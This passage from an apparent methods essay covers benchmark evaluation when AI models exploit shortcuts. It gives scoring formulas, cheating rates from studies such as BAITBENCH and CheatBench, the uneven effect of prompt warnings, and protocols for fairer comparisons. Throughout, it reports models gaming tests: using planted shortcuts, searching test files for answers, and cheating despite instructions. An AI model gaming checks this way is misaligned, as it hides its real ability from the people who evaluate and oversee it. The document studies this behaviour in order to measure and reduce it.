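A simpler pass rate makes the assumptions easier to see. Let h be the share of runs that passed honestly, x the share that used a shortcut, and q the share of those exploited runs that the model could have passed without it. Its true ability is then

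C = h + qx

Suppose that out of 100 runs, 40 passed honestly, 30 used a shortcut and 30 failed honestly.

- Counting exploited runs as failures assumes q = 0 and gives 40%. This is a lower bound, and it is most severe on the method whose model exploits most.
- Counting them as successes assumes q = 1 and gives 70%, an upper bound.
- Discarding them gives 40/70 ≈ 57%. This assumes that the model would have passed the exploited tasks as often as it passed the rest.

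The assumption behind discarding runs that use shortcuts is doubtful because models often take shortcuts on the tasks they find hardest. Discarding those runs therefore leaves an easier test. In METR's case, it left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

Researchers can measure q by closing the shortcut and rerunning the same tasks. On SWE-bench Pro, it was roughly 70%. The cybersecurity study gives a rougher estimate. With no instruction about cheating, the 22 models passed 132 tasks honestly and 78 with some cheating. With the strictest instruction, they passed 174 honestly. If the 42 additional honest passes were all on tasks where the models had cheated before, q was about 54%.

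Individual models can be much further from q = 0. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 of the 23 puzzles, but only 8 without cheating. After a plain instruction to solve the puzzles legitimately, it passed 20 without cheating. Counting exploited runs as failures would have given it a score of 35%, although it could apparently solve 87%. Kouremetis and colleagues ran each condition only once and warn that differences of up to four tasks may be due to chance, but here legitimate passes rose by twelve.

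When a rerun isn't possible, researchers can report two scores for each method, one counting exploited runs as failures and the other counting them as successes. If method X beats method Y even when X's exploited runs count as failures and Y's count as successes, the ranking doesn't depend on how many exploited runs would have succeeded without the exploit.

### Telling models not to cheat

The easiest control to add is a warning in the prompt, but it isn't reliable. In *BAITBENCH*, seven agents used the planted shortcuts in 57.1% of runs overall. The rate was 60.2% when the prompt only asked for a good score and 54.0% when the prompt also warned against leaks and similar shortcuts. Asking agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it made almost no difference (55.6% without this request and 56.3% with it).

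The 54.0% figure is more informative because the warning makes the shortcut much harder to excuse. Without the warning, an agent could reasonably think that looking up a user's average is part of the job, since many real prediction systems serve the same users repeatedly. Six of the seven agents showed some awareness of the shortcut in most of their exploited runs, so ignorance doesn't seem to be the main problem.

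Instructions worked better in the cybersecurity study. Models tried to cheat on 33.0% of tasks without an instruction, 18.6% with a plain one, and 8.5% with one that listed prohibited actions and threatened automatic failure. Eight of the 22 models still passed at least one task by cheating under the strictest instruction. Searches for published solutions fell sharply with instructions, while attempts to find answers in the test's own files and software became slightly more common. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the contrast doesn't show that threats work better than warnings.

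CheatBench covers ten kinds of work, including mathematical research, writing and board games. Most of its prompts leave the expectation of honest work implicit, as an interviewer would. Overall cheating rates ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. Phan and colleagues found that adding "Don't cheat!" or a reminder to submit one's own work could reduce cheating substantially, but Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more after the reminder. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew in *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* that such instructions can sometimes be effective. The article adds that imprecise wording can have unintended consequences.

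The harness can affect a model's cheating rate more than the instruction does. Averaged over nine of the ten categories, Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 41.6% of cases with its developer's harness and 96.6% with a general one. A low cheating rate in one set-up is therefore weak evidence that the rate will be low in another.

Instructions also complicate comparisons because they affect models unequally. The warning in *BAITBENCH* cut GPT-5.4's exploitation rate by 24.4 points but raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's by 8.3, though the rise may be chance. If one training method makes a model more obedient, a warning will remove more exploitation from that method's score than from another's. It makes sense to give every model the same clear instruction, since it is easy to add and establishes what counts as breaking the rules, but it can't replace closing the shortcut.

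### Deciding in advance

To avoid picking a favourable analysis later, researchers should preregister the main benchmark, the number of runs, the saved version of the model they will test and how they will treat exploited runs. METR's three estimates show how much that last decision can matter.

A preregistered experiment can still be badly designed. One that trained only Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tested it only on MATH-500 could have seemed to confirm the value of a reward that works no better than a coin flip. Preregistration takes little computing time, but it requires planning, and parts of the plan may fail, as Zhang's checks of wrong code did.

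### A minimum protocol for a method paper

Tu and colleagues' standard covers budgets, unanswered questions, confidence and contamination. The following list keeps most of that and adds checks for exploitation.

1. Measure the untrained model with the same prompt, extractor and number of attempts as the trained one. Compare the result with published figures and explain any large difference.
2. Train each version at least three times, preferably five, and report every run. Choose the saved version without looking at test scores.
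3. Train a control that lacks only the claimed ingredient. For a new reward, use random or format-only rewards. For a new architecture, put an ordinary network in the same training pipeline.
4. Fuzz the verifier before training, and check that it still accepts correct answers in unusual formats.
5. Include at least one test that is newer than the model or shows no sign of contamination.
6. For agents, remove later project history and block access to published solutions. For other models, apply a stricter check to the final outputs. Test the baseline in the same way.
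7. Read a random sample of successful runs from each version. Finding no exploits in 50 runs still leaves a rate of up to about 6% plausible, so a larger sample is better if the claimed gain is small.
8. Report how many questions each model left unanswered, and give the score with exploited runs counted both as failures and as successes.

### A fuller protocol for a surprising claim

A claim that a model can learn without correct answers, or that a tiny network can beat much larger ones, needs stronger evidence. Comparing a new method, an established one and a control with three runs each takes nine training runs. Ten runs each on two model families takes 60. That expense is hard to justify for every paper, but it is reasonable for a result that other teams are likely to build on. In addition to the minimum, the researchers should:

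1. Preregister the main comparison, including the smallest difference that would matter in practice.
2. Repeat it on at least two model families with different training data, and include ordinary correct rewards on each as a reference.
3. Test combinations of the main components, with settings tuned separately for each version.
4. Write enough new questions to detect the claimed gain, and keep them private until testing is finished.
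5. Ask another team, or an AI agent, to look for changes to the benchmark that keep the tasks the same but destroy the gain. Confirm any loss on fresh tasks.
6. Train again with the discovered shortcuts closed, so that the comparison shows what each method teaches without them.
7. Have people label transcripts from every method without knowing which method produced them, and use those labels to measure the model judge's errors.
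8. Release the trained models, the outputs and the test software, and have an independent group repeat the main comparison before anyone treats the method as established.
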